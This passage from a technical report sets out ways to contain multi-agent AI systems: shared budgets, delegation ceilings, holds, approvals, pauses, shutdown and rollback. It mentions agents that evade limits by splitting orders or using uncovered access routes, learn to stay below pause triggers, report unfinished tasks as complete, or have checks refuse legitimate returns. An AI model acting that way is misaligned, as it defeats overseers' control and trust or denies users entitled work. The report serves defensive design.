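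Under the quotas, the agents commit less than half as much, but this is an advantage only because the demand was false. If real demand had called for two orders, the quotas would have blocked the second while $60,000 went unused. Moving $10,000 from freight to purchasing would allow that order but leave too little for the $18,000 booking. Moving marketing's $10,000 to purchasing instead would allow both orders and the booking, as the ledger did. The right division depends on which work the retailer can most easily do without, which may change from week to week.

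The size of the budget matters more than the choice of mechanism. The next table shows what the same cascade would commit under budgets of different sizes.

| Ledger budget | Committed | What the agents buy |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | One order |
| $100,000 | $98,000 | Two orders and their freight |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | Five orders, with no money left for freight |
| $350,000 | $306,000 | Everything |

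With a $200,000 budget, the purchasing agent spends all the money before the freight agent can book transport. The retailer can avoid this by setting aside money for freight with each order, as O'Neil's transactions set aside stock. Each order then takes $49,000 from the budget, including $9,000 for half a freight booking, so the budget would cover four orders with their transport.

### What to count

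Money is the obvious unit for a retailer's shared budget, but someone has to decide which amounts count. The ledger should count each order at its full value, not just the deposit, and exclude the treasury agent's credit, as the earlier total of $306,000 did.

A money limit can miss a fault that produces hundreds of tiny purchases, and it doesn't cover deletions or messages that cost nothing. A limit on the number of actions would catch the purchases, while a limit on irreversible effects would cover deletions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) combines such limits by writing a budget as a list of whole numbers, one for each unit. An action has to stay within every limit on the list. By default, one unit can't be exchanged for another, so an agent can't use leftover dollars to make an extra deletion. The retailer's list might be $100,000, ten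 actions and no deletions.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* also mentions time and the probability of an unrecoverable error as possible units. A limit on probability comes closest to what a company cares about, but someone would have to estimate that probability for every action, whereas a program can count dollars and deletions exactly.

### How long the budget lasts

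A budget that renews at fixed times can let agents commit two full budgets in quick succession. If the retailer's $100,000 renews on the hour, its agents could commit $98,000 just before ten o'clock and another $98,000 just after. Renewing more often makes this worse. If the $100,000 renews every 10 minutes, an oversight latency of 45 minutes can overlap six periods, so the agents could commit up to $600,000 before anyone stopped them, almost twice what they committed with no shared budget.

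A rolling window avoids the jump at the hour because it always counts the preceding 60 minutes. It protects the company only if it is at least as long as the oversight latency. If a fault at 9 p.m. might go unnoticed until 9 a.m., an hourly limit of $100,000 allows about $1.2 million overnight. The retailer could set a daily limit alongside the hourly one, or a lower limit for hours when nobody is on duty.

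A budget can also renew by accident if it is tied to a session, meaning one continuous piece of work by the agents. Muruaga's system keeps a separate record of past actions for each session. In one test, an attack that split its steps between two sessions got through, a limitation Muruaga acknowledges. A proactive agent that starts a new session for each trigger could likewise get a fresh budget every time another agent's action triggers it.

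### One budget for the group or one for each event

The $100,000 ledger covers everything the agents do, whatever prompted it. The retailer could instead set a budget for each originating event, such as the arrival of a sales file, and charge every action that follows from it to that budget.

Limits per event can be much tighter, because one event normally leads to few purchases. At the same price per item, the correct forecast of 500 units would have called for only $20,000 of goods. The retailer might allow $35,000 per forecast, enough for the goods, some freight and a margin. The purchasing agent's first order, at $40,000, would exceed this limit and be refused, and the retailer would commit nothing unless the agent then placed a smaller order.

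Counting by event works only if each action records the event that led to it. The freight agent reads the order book and may never see the sales file, so the order has to include the file's identifier and the harness has to copy it into the booking. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* attaches a similar label to each budget. The label names the original grant, the task, the purpose and the expiry date, among other things. An agent that passes on part of its budget can narrow the label but not widen it.

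Limits per event don't cap total spending. If a software fault corrupts 20 sales files, the agents could spend up to $35,000 on each, or $700,000 altogether. A careful company would set a small limit for each event and a larger one for the whole group.

### What happens at the limit

The simplest rule is to refuse any action that would exceed the remaining budget, but agents may keep trying. In the TeamBench runs where the harness enforced the limit, the agents attempted between 1 and 32 further commands after reaching it. A purchasing agent might split its order into smaller ones or look for another supplier. With $2,000 left in the ledger, it could still buy something for $1,500 because of the false forecast.

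Muruaga's rules suspend work when an action would exceed a ceiling. For the retailer, the first refusal could freeze every action that traces back to the same forecast, while other work continues. If the retailer can't trace actions to events, it would have to freeze the whole group, which is safer but more disruptive.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* suggests that an agent near its limit should scale back its approach or negotiate for more resources. This is sensible for computing time, where the worst outcome is usually an unfinished task. It is riskier for commitments, because an agent relying on a false forecast would have a persuasive case for a larger budget. A person should decide whether to increase the budget, with the original sales file at hand.

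A refusal can also serve as an alarm. The retailer's existing spending check raised an alert at minute 20, but the ledger would refuse the third order at minute 4. If the manager still needed 25 minutes to notice, decide and stop the agents, they would stop at minute 29 instead of minute 45. Meanwhile, the budget would keep the total below $100,000.

### Budgets that pass down a chain of delegation

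Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, along with permission to act. Muruaga's delegation budget limits what each agent in such a chain can do. The harness or other trusted software sets it when a session starts, and the agents can't change it. It has six ceilings:

- the number of times an agent may pass authority on
- the total "blast radius", a score for potential damage
- the number of irreversible effects
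- the sensitivity of the data involved
- the combination of actions across different domains
- the cost of computing

To calculate the blast radius, the company scores each resource from 0 to 1. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% how sensitive the data are. In Muruaga's example, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, an external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

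Muruaga proves that the damage within an agent's reach can't grow as authority passes down the chain. Let R_i be the set of resources that agent i has permission to use, β_i its damage ceiling and u_i the amount of the ceiling already used. The agent can reach a resource r only if r is in R_i and

blast(r) ≤ β_i − u_i

When agent i − 1 delegates to agent i, the new agent's permissions, R_i, include nothing outside R_(i−1). Its budget ceiling can't be higher than the previous agent's, so β_i ≤ β_(i−1). It also inherits everything already used, so u_i ≥ u_(i−1). The amount left, β_i − u_i, is therefore no larger than it was for the previous agent. The same argument applies at every later handoff.

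The proof allows the reach to stay the same at every handoff, but Muruaga's default setting reduces it by multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 each time. If the person who starts the session has a ceiling of 1 and nothing has happened yet, the first agent gets 0.7, which rules out the production database and external email. The third agent gets 0.34, enough for a calendar entry but not for the shared document. A company whose third agent writes to suppliers would need a multiplier closer to 1.

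The result assumes that software outside the agents calculates the permissions and keeps the running total, updating it before each action, and that every resource has the same score throughout the chain. If the company scores a dangerous resource too low, the proof still holds but the protection is weak. Muruaga ran 99 constructed scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, and all gave the expected result. These tests show that the software follows the rules, but not whether a company has chosen suitable scores.

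The theorem also applies to only one line of delegation at a time. Suppose an agent with a remaining budget of 0.6 delegates to two others, and each inherits the full 0.6. Neither can reach more than the first agent could, but unless they share a running total, they could together use 1.2. This is the same problem as in Proposition 3.3.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) handles such branches by also requiring that the budgets an agent gives to others, plus what it uses itself, fit within its own budget. An agent with a budget of 0.6 could use 0.1 itself and give 0.3 to one agent and 0.2 to another. If every agent in the tree obeys this condition and stays within its budget, their total use can't exceed the budget at the top. This holds even if agents retry failed steps, because retries draw on the same budget.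 A program can check the allocation before any agent starts.

Delegation budgets suit the retailer less well, because its agents react to each other without handing over authority. The forecasting agent has no authority to spend, so if the purchasing agent could inherit only the forecaster's authority, it could never buy anything. When agents trigger each other in this way, the budget has to come from the event that started the chain or from the company itself.

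### A precedent in stock trading

US law already requires something close to a shared budget for automated trading. In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or give their customers that access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, requires these brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. According to SEC staff guidance, the rule is meant to protect the broker, other market participants and the stability of the financial system.

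Several features of the rule carry over to AI agents. The limits apply before an order enters the market, when the broker can still refuse it without loss. In LegalFix's copy of the text, they also apply "in the aggregate", so a broker can't comply by checking each order separately. The version on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control. Similarly, the retailer's limit should be in software that the retailer runs, where neither an agent nor a supplier can change it.

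The rule also makes a person responsible. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Brokers should also set finer limits where appropriate, the briefing says, for example by sector or individual security. A retailer could set limits by product or supplier.

The rule was in force in 2012 but did not protect Knight Capital, because the firm had not connected its account limit to its order router. The regulator later found that Knight's controls fell short of the rule. Brokers apply pre-trade limits to large volumes of fast orders, which suggests that such limits are practical, but Knight's case shows that a company can have a limit that its systems do not enforce.

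Trading is an easier case in some respects. Share orders have a standard format and a price, and they reach the exchange through a small number of gateways. A retailer's commitment can be an order, an email accepting a quotation or a click on a supplier's website. The retailer needs to send all of them through the harness before a ledger can count them.

### How shared budgets fail

A ledger can't reliably enforce a shared budget if it checks the balance and records the spending in separate steps. Suppose $60,000 remains and two orders of $40,000 arrive at once. If the ledger checks both before it records either, it admits both and the agents overspend by $20,000. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets for model use, and found this kind of race between agents in 11 catalogued cases. When Khan tested the same pattern, a shared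 counter without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while a counter with a proper lock and two other careful designs never did. The incidents come from public reports by software developers, so they show that the fault recurs but not how common it is.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, avoids the race by reserving the largest possible cost before an action starts and charging the actual cost afterwards. It releases the reservation if the action certainly never began. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the full amount. The retailer should likewise charge an order in full when a supplier's system fails to reply, because the supplier may have accepted it.

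Reservations can make a budget look more spent than it is. Khan's default method for model calls reserved four to six times what the calls cost. A more exact method came close to the real cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Over-reserving is less of a problem for purchase orders, which usually have a known price, but it could matter for services that charge by use.

Faulty actions can also use up budget that sound ones need. Once the false forecast has used $98,000 of the retailer's ledger, a sound order for another product would fail. An attacker could block sound orders by prompting agents to make harmless purchases until the budget runs out. Setting a separate limit for each event reduces the problem. So does reserving part of the budget for urgent work, but that leaves less for everything else.

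Refusals keep agents from completing some of their users' tasks even when there is no attack. Muruaga compared agents with and without the full set of controls on 949 test cases. The controls lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could grant missing approvals. The budget was one of several controls, so it probably accounts for only part of the reduction.

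Companies that dislike such refusals may raise the limit until it no longer restrains anything. At $350,000, the retailer's ledger would never have refused an action in this cascade. Rule 15c3-5 leaves room for the same problem because the SEC staff's 2014 guidance, as Mondaq reports, left the amounts to brokers' "reasonable business judgment". A company can test a proposed limit by replaying past months against it. The limit is too high if it would have stopped neither the sound work nor the largest known fault. If no limit would stop the fault and let the sound work through, the company probably needs to count by event or by product.

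A budget can also count the wrong thing. In an earlier round of Heng's experiment, with 27 runs, the guard made no difference because it counted entries in the task's internal record, which the task already limited. Meanwhile, the teams ran between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. An agent can also escape the count by acting through a route the ledger doesn't cover, similar to what the coding agent at PocketOS did with the token it found.

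Harmful actions that use little of a budget are the hardest for it to control. The PocketOS deletion was a single command that cost nothing to run. A limit on irreversible effects would have stopped it only if the limit had been zero, which isn't workable for a company whose agents sometimes need to delete files. In one of Muruaga's tests, 60.4% of the attacks that did direct harm still succeeded under a complete set of rules against dangerous combinations, because each needed only a single permitted action. A budget limits what accumulates over many actions, so it offers little protection when the first action does all the damage. Such actions need approval before they take effect.

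## Deciding which actions must wait, and stopping the rest

Requiring a person to approve every action might catch a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but the requests would soon overwhelm the reviewers. A company therefore needs to decide which actions its agents can take immediately and which should wait for approval, based mainly on how hard each action is to undo. It also needs a way to stop its agents quickly, because some faults will get past any set of checks.

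### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, classes actions as reversible ("compensable"), reversible at a cost ("partially compensable") or irreversible ("non-compensable"). The company assigns these classes when it writes its rules, before any agent acts. An agent may take an irreversible action, such as sending an email, only if a rule explicitly authorises it.

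*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of sorting into a procedure that software can run before each action. A person first writes down how each of the agent's tools affects the outside world and what could undo the effect. Each entry has one of five types, shown here with examples from the retailer.

| Type of entry | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another action reverses it exactly | Closing a draft order, which the agent can reopen | w |
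| Reversible while a condition holds | An order the supplier cancels free of charge until packing starts | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another action makes up for part of it | An order the supplier cancels for a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| Uses something up for good | Deleting the only copy of a file | 0 |
| Has an effect outside the system | Emailing a customer | 0 |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, records how confident the person is in the entry. The loss is a fixed figure for each kind of loss, such as a cancellation fee. Before the agent acts, the software looks for a sequence of steps π that would undo the action, and checks any conditions against the current database. The sequence scores as low as its weakest step u:

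φ(π) = min φ(u)

Suppose undoing an order takes two steps, cancelling the order for a 10% fee and cancelling its freight for a 30% fee, and w is 0.95 for each. The steps score 0.855 and 0.665, so the sequence scores 0.665. Kang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.80, so their software would not place this order. It also blocks any change that it finds no way to undo completely.

The score reflects the kind of loss but not its size. A 10% fee counts the same on a $40 order as on a $40,000 one, so the retailer would also need a dollar threshold. The software also relies on a complete list and never tests the steps it finds. If the list includes a way to reopen a closed account but does not mention the history that closing it erases, the software may approve the closure.

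### What happened when software refused hard-to-undo actions

Kang and colleagues tested the procedure on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They ran six small and mid-sized models with and without the check, attempting 150 runs for each combination. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Models that did better with the check | Largest gain | Largest loss |
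|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Shop | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
| Phone company | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

The check helped the four weaker models at the airline but hurt the two stronger ones. In the shop, it cut the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 0.455 to 0.213. Most of the actions it blocked there were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are entitled to request.

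Careful sorting may explain little of even the airline gains. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed so many entries that the software blocked almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full list. Presumably, a weak agent makes so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all its changes helps. The scores also measure completed tasks, and nobody judged which of the blocked actions would have done harm.

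These results are a good argument against refusing actions just because they are hard to undo. Reversibility indicates how much harm a mistake would do, but a correct action, such as a customer's return, can also be irreversible. The reversibility classes are more useful for deciding how long an action should wait and whether a person needs to see it.

### Why the class of an action changes

Suppose the retailer's suppliers allow free cancellation for 30 minutes after an order. Each order looks reversible when the purchasing agent places it. But a person who intervenes at minute 45 can't cancel any of the six orders for free, because even the newest is 38 minutes old. Software that checks whether an order is reversible only when the agent is about to place it would miss this problem. A safer rule is to classify an action by how difficult or expensive it would be to undo at the end of the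 oversight latency. By that rule, Railway's current 48-hour window for undoing a deletion is ample on a Tuesday, but too short if a deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday goes unnoticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

An action's class can also change when other agents act on its result. At minute 1, the retailer could have replaced the false forecast at no cost, but by minute 8 suppliers had accepted six orders because of it. Similarly, if an agent adds 500 units to the stock record by mistake and a sales agent sells 200 of them before anyone notices, restoring the old record still leaves the retailer owing customers 200 units it doesn't have. Tallam notes that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. The architecture uses a standard database method to detect such conflicts but does not work out the details.

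The retailer can account for this with its map of which agent reacts to what. For each action, it lists what the other agents would do in response before a person could intervene, then puts the action and those responses in the class of the worst one among them. A new forecast then belongs in the same class as the orders it triggers, unless something makes those orders wait.

Contracts also affect whether an action can be reversed. Undoing a commitment to another organisation depends on its cooperation, a dispute process or the courts, so Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing cancellation periods in advance for high-value commitments. If the suppliers agreed to free cancellation for two days, the same order would move from "reversible at a cost" to "reversible" with no change to the software.

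### Proceed, hold or wait for approval

Each class then gets its own treatment.

| Class | Example | Treatment | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a draft order | Proceed and record it | The action stands |
| Reversible at a cost | A $40,000 order with a cancellation fee | Hold | The action goes ahead when the hold ends |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a sales file | Wait for approval | The action never happens |

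The last column shows the main difference between a hold and an approval. A hold gives people a chance to object to an action that is assumed to be probably right. It needs little attention when all is well, but it protects nobody if no one is watching. Requiring approval remains safe even then, but sound actions must also wait until someone is available to approve them.

An action's class alone can't determine whether it must wait, because many irreversible actions are trivial. If a retailer required staff to approve every email, they would learn to approve without reading. Tallam requires a rule to explicitly authorise irreversible actions, but a person need not approve each one. A standing rule could allow order confirmations to existing customers and count them against a shared limit. Reid and colleagues would let software handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people those that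 are high-impact, irreversible, external, unfamiliar or uncertain. Taken literally, "external" would include nearly everything a purchasing agent does, so a company would have to narrow the list.

European law allows a similar gradation. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, as generally requiring intervention only where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. If an action's irreversibility would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, a person must be able to intervene in real time, not just review the action afterwards. They also want companies to document the consequences of not acting. A shop loses some sales if its order for garden chairs is late, but a hospital could run out of a drug while an order waits for approval.

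### How long a hold must last

A hold has to outlast the time people need to intervene. If an agent decides on an action t minutes after the seed fault and a stop takes effect at minute L, the hold H has to satisfy

H ≥ L − t

The retailer's purchasing agent decided on its first order at minute 2 and the stop took effect at minute 45, so a hold of at least 43 minutes would have kept every order from going out. In every scenario in the table, only the orders are held. In all but the last row, the other agents react when an order goes out to the supplier.

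| Hold on each order | Orders due to go out | Committed when the stop takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Minutes 2 to 7 | $306,000 |
| 30 minutes | Minutes 32 to 37 | $294,000 |
| 40 minutes | Minutes 42 to 47 | $120,000 |
| 60 minutes | Minutes 62 to 67 | $0 |
| 60 minutes, with other agents reacting to pending orders | Minutes 62 to 67 | $66,000 |

The 30-minute hold prevents only the $12,000 promotion. All six orders go out before the person acts, and the freight agent still has time to book transport. The 60-minute hold prevents the orders, the freight bookings and the promotion if the other agents wait for orders to go out. If they react to pending orders, the retailer cancels all six but has already paid for three freight bookings and a promotion for goods that will never arrive.

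The retailer's spending check has to count pending orders, even though the freight and marketing agents must not act on them. The check raised its alert at minute 20, 13 minutes after the last order. If it counted only orders that had gone out, a 60-minute hold would delay the alert to minute 80 and the stop to minute 105. By then the agents would have committed the full $306,000. The purchasing agent also needs to see its own pending orders, or it may conclude that the stock is still missing and order it again.

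A hold based on how quickly staff respond on weekdays will be too short at night. The retailer could instead release orders only after someone has been on duty for an hour, so an order created at 9 p.m. would go out at 10 a.m. The delay matters little if the stock takes weeks to arrive, but a supplier's quotation might expire in the meantime.

The delays from holds also add up along a chain. With 60-minute holds on orders, freight and promotions, the retailer's last action would take effect at minute 195 instead of minute 15, even when the forecast was correct. Holding only the forecast for an hour would delay the chain once, and people would check one number instead of ten actions. But they would miss faults that enter later, such as a purchasing agent misreading a correct forecast. Holding both the forecast and the orders may be a sensible compromise.

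### Letting other work continue

Nannini and colleagues recommend software that traces how an agent's planned actions depend on each other. When one action is held for a person to decide on, the software suspends only the branches that need that action's output and lets the rest continue. Once the person has decided, the software reassesses the suspended actions against current information before any of them goes ahead. They argue that without this, approvals would become a bottleneck and companies would be tempted to cut back on oversight.

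At the retailer, holding an order for one product would delay its freight booking, while orders for other products went out as usual. But the recommendation has a gap in cases like the false forecast, where the orders all come from the forecast and don't use each other's output. If only the first order were waiting for approval, the software could send the other five in the meantime. The retailer would also need to trace each order back to its originating event, as it would for a budget per event, so that rejecting one order can stop the others.

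Some dependencies don't appear in the data that agents pass on. For example, two otherwise unrelated orders may compete for the same warehouse space or for the last of the budget. Nannini and colleagues propose a design for selective continuation but don't test it, so it is unclear how often software would wrongly treat two actions as independent.

### Checking again when the action takes effect

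Software can catch some orders that go out of date during a hold by checking whether anything the agent relied on has changed. Heng proves a version of this idea, Proposition 4.1, which database designers know as optimistic concurrency control:

1. Each item of stored information has a version number, which rises with every change.
2. When an agent proposes an action, the harness records the version of every item the proposal depended on.
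3. Just before the action takes effect, the harness compares those versions with the current ones. If any differ, it refuses the action.
4. The comparison and the resulting change happen as one step, so nothing can alter the information in between.

The outcome is then the same as if the agents had taken turns. With language models, the second step is the hardest because the list must include everything in the model's context that influenced the proposal, such as a price it read five messages earlier, even if the final order doesn't mention it.

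In Study V, Heng tested this on the phone-company part of τ²-bench, using one OpenAI model. Heng changed a fact after the agent had read it but before it acted. Agents with no safeguard acted on the old fact in all ten runs. So did agents whose harness applied ordinary rules to the current state, because the action still passed those rules. Agents with version checks did so in none of their ten runs. The benchmark's grader didn't penalise acting on the old fact, so a company that relied on such scores would have missed the problem.

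In other tasks in the study, someone silently undid a change after the agent had made it. Without monitoring, agents treated the job as done and scored close to zero. When the harness sent one notice that the change no longer held, the agent redid it in all 15 runs. The harness did not refuse any correct actions in the control tasks. Heng introduced all the failures deliberately, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often a business would need it.

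Version checks work well with holds. If someone at the retailer corrected the forecast at minute 30, the harness would block all six pending orders when their holds ended, even if nobody had cancelled them. But the check only catches information that has changed since the agent read it. The retailer's forecast was wrong from the start, so if nobody noticed the error, the version number would stay the same and the orders would go out.

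Longer holds also cause more refusals. If there is a 1% chance each minute that something the agent read will change, only 55% of orders would be accepted after a 60-minute hold (0.99⁶⁰). Most of those changes might be harmless, such as a corrected spelling in a product description. The retailer can reduce the problem by tracking only the items that affect whether an order is valid, though someone has to identify them. The retailer also can't lock a supplier's price list while it compares versions, so the order would have to state the price it relies on, allowing the supplier to reject it if the price has changed.

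### Pausing automatically

Holds and approvals apply to actions the company has classified in advance, while an automatic pause responds to a pattern across actions, such as an unusual rate or value. Reid and colleagues describe tiered versions for shared environments, which first slow agents down and pause the whole system only if the pattern continues. They also recommend hiding the exact trigger from participants, because agents might learn to stay just below it.

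Suppose the retailer pauses its agents when one of them tries to place a third order within ten minutes. The pause comes at minute 4, after two orders worth $80,000. If the pause covers only the purchasing agent, the freight agent still books transport for those two orders and the marketing agent still buys its promotion, which brings the total to $110,000. A pause triggered by the twelvefold jump in the forecast would come at minute 0 and prevent all of this spending. Neither rule would pause the agents if the forecast were 30% too high and led to one slightly larger order.

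False alarms can easily outnumber real ones, because faults are rare. If the retailer makes 1,000 forecasts a year and two are badly wrong, a trigger that catches both and misfires on 2% of the others will produce about 20 false alarms and two real ones. After a few months, the staff may well resume the agents without looking, or raise the threshold until the trigger catches nothing. The retailer could estimate how often a proposed trigger would misfire by running it on past forecasts before switching the pause on.

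### Withdrawing authority in the middle of a task

A company can stop an agent without switching it off by withdrawing its authority to act. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, the agent's owner realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. OWASP calls this problem workflow authorization drift.

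Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, handles outdated approvals by numbering each version of an agent's authority. In one example, a trading agent receives approval for an order under version 41, and the order joins a queue. The agent's trading limit then falls, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software compares the two numbers, refuses the order and requires a fresh approval, so nobody has to search the queue for orders that are no longer valid.

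The software has to make the comparison where the action takes effect. If it checked the version only when the order joined the queue, the order would pass and go out an hour later under the old limit. Shajari tested the method in a program with a simulated broker, and the software rejected outdated orders at a local gateway. The tests didn't cover the harder case in which authority changes between the final comparison and the moment a real broker accepts the order.

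An agent can also lose authority in stages. Shajari suggests that in a severe market disruption, a trading agent might take smaller positions, seek human approval for each trade, or only make recommendations. The retailer could likewise let its purchasing agent keep drafting orders while a person investigates the forecast, so that the orders are ready to send if the forecast is right.

Tallam adds a safeguard for cases where the withdrawal never reaches the agent. Every permission has an expiry time, and an agent that passes a permission on can shorten that time but not extend it, so long-running work needs regular renewals. If the retailer's permissions last ten minutes, an agent that misses a stop signal still loses its authority within ten minutes, provided the renewal service has received the signal. However, a fault in the renewal service would stop every agent in the company.

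### Reaching sub-agents and queued work

An agent that starts other agents can leave them running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal passes it to every agent it has started. They also recommend limits on how long agents may run, how many there may be, and how many resources they may use, in case some agents miss the signal.

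Recursive shutdown sends a stop signal down the chain of delegation, from an agent to the sub-agents it started. In the retailer's case, sending that signal to the forecasting agent would stop none of the spending, because the forecasting agent never started the purchasing agent. The signal has to follow the map of what each agent reacts to. It also has to reach work that no running agent still controls, such as queued orders, scheduled jobs and automatic retries.

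A quicker method is to block the actions first and stop the agents afterwards. Since every order passes through the harness, the retailer could have the harness refuse all outside actions. The agents might keep running for several minutes, but they could not make any commitments. If the harness applied the block at once, the retailer would save the 5 minutes its stop signal takes to reach every agent. The block works only if agents have no way to take outside actions except through the harness.

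The block needs an exception for the people dealing with the fault, because cancelling an order is also an outside action. Someone should then check the ledger or the suppliers' records to confirm that the orders have stopped, because an agent's own report isn't enough. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported that tasks were complete while the state of the system showed otherwise.

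Restarting is also risky. If the harness releases an hour of queued work at once, other agents may all react at the same time, much as AWS's systems became overloaded when its database came back. The retailer should release the queue gradually and apply the version checks to each item.

### The harm done by stopping halfway

Stopping a task partway can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting it. If the retailer's forecast had been right and a false alarm had stopped its agents at minute 9, the retailer would have had six orders and no transport. The goods would have waited at the suppliers' warehouses, perhaps at a daily charge. If an agent stops after taking a customer's payment but before recording the order, the customer has neither the goods nor a record of the payment.

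Tallam identifies the moment just before an action takes effect as the last point at which software can prevent it without compensating for it afterward. This is the natural place to stop a single action. For a group of actions that belong together, the retailer should mark safe stopping points, such as before the first order or after booking freight for an accepted order. A stop signal would then block new orders but let an agent finish a short, cheap step that completes an existing commitment. This slows the stop slightly and allows a faulty agent one more action, so it suits an $18,000 freight booking better than a $2 million payment.

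### Whether software should stop agents without a person

The main argument for automatic stops is speed. The retailer's first order went out two minutes after the false forecast, sooner than people could realistically have responded. Automatic stops also work when reviewers are overloaded or asleep. Nobody has to understand the fault first, as the five-second trading pause during the flash crash showed. A mistaken pause is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken purchase.

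The strongest argument against automatic stops is that they are also actions software takes, possibly on false information. In the AWS outage, automatic health checks removed working machines from service until engineers turned off the automatic removal. In Sotiropoulos's cyber-defence example, the only harm is that agents shut things down in response to a false alert. An attacker who learns what triggers a stop can also use it to halt a company's business at will.

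Both arguments can be right because the cost of a mistaken stop varies widely between businesses. If there are ten false alarms for every real one, as in the forecast example, and a pause saves $306,000 when the alarm is real, automatic pauses save money overall as long as each false alarm costs less than $30,600. Delaying an order for ordinary stock by a few hours costs far less than that. A false alarm that shuts down a hospital's drug orders or a company's network could cost far more, so in those cases the software might only slow the agents down and call someone.

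It makes sense for the retailer to let software pause the agents at any hour but leave the restart to a person who has compared the forecast with the original sales file. The software detects only that a number is unusual, and that number may look normal an hour later because the agents have stopped, even if the forecast is still wrong. If the person doesn't arrive until morning, correct orders will be a few hours late.

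## Undoing what has been committed

Stopping the retailer's agents at minute 45 cancels nothing. Six suppliers have accepted orders, three freight bookings stand, and the marketing agent has paid for a promotion. People tend to call everything that comes next "rolling back", but it involves three separate operations, and each needs a different kind of cooperation:

- To restore an agent's state, the company needs only its own software. An operator returns the forecasting agent to a checkpoint from before minute 0, which removes the false forecast from that agent's records.
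- To compensate a half-finished workflow, the company needs tools that accept reversing requests. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels both so that the traveller doesn't pay for half a trip.
- To offset effects outside the system, the company needs other people to agree. A supplier may accept a cancellation for a fee, or refuse because the goods have already left.

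Few researchers have built any of this into agents. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works in their June 2026 survey (about 6%) and call it "the rarest capability". They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete census, so the figure doesn't show how many companies can restore their agents.

### Restoring agents that have exchanged messages

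Restoring an agent that worked alone is fairly simple and can be enough. In the Villanova study of failed runs, the annotating model labeled 35 of 95 cases as ones where restoring the agent's own earlier state would have sufficed. Restoration gets harder once agents have exchanged messages, because restoring one can force others back too. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978; first published in 1975) called this the domino effect.

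Suppose the retailer's forecasting and purchasing agents send each other forecasts and order totals. The forecasting agent saves checkpoints at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40, and the purchasing agent at 9:10, 9:30 and 9:50. At 9:55 an operator finds a fault in the forecasting agent.

1. The operator returns the forecasting agent to 9:40, which erases a forecast it sent at 9:45.
2. The purchasing agent now holds a forecast that, according to the restored records, nobody sent. It has to return to its last checkpoint before 9:45, which is 9:30.
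3. That erases an order total it sent at 9:35, so the forecasting agent has to go back to 9:20.
4. That erases a forecast from 9:25, so the purchasing agent goes back to 9:10.
5. That erases an order total from 9:15, so the forecasting agent goes back to 9:00.

Because of the fault, one agent has lost 55 minutes of work instead of the 15 it should have lost, and the other has lost 45. With more messages, both could be rolled back to their starting states. This happens only when messages go in both directions. In a one-way chain like the retailer's original one, restoring the forecasting agent rolls back each later agent only once.

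In Randell's remedy, the "conversation", a group of processes saves checkpoints together, and its members exchange messages only with each other until all of them have passed their checks. If one fails, they all return to the shared starting point. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, divide later methods into those that use only checkpoints, whether or not the processes coordinate them, and those that also keep a log. With a log, a restored process can receive the same messages again and return to the state it was in before the failure. This requires the process to respond to the same messages in the same way each time, which a language model may not do.

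Software can also limit a rollback to the affected agents. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a system that logs every action and message with its identifier, source, destination and status, and records the dependencies between steps in a graph. When a step fails, the system notifies the steps that depend on it and restores or replans only those. At the retailer, agents handling other products could keep working.

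Restoring the right agents may still leave copies of the false belief behind. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, such as a summary. If the marketing agent had noted that demand was up twelvefold, correcting the forecast file wouldn't change that note. Summaries can also drop an exact date or reference that a later action needs. An agent that remembers booking freight but has lost the booking number can't easily cancel the booking.

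### Why outputs need special treatment

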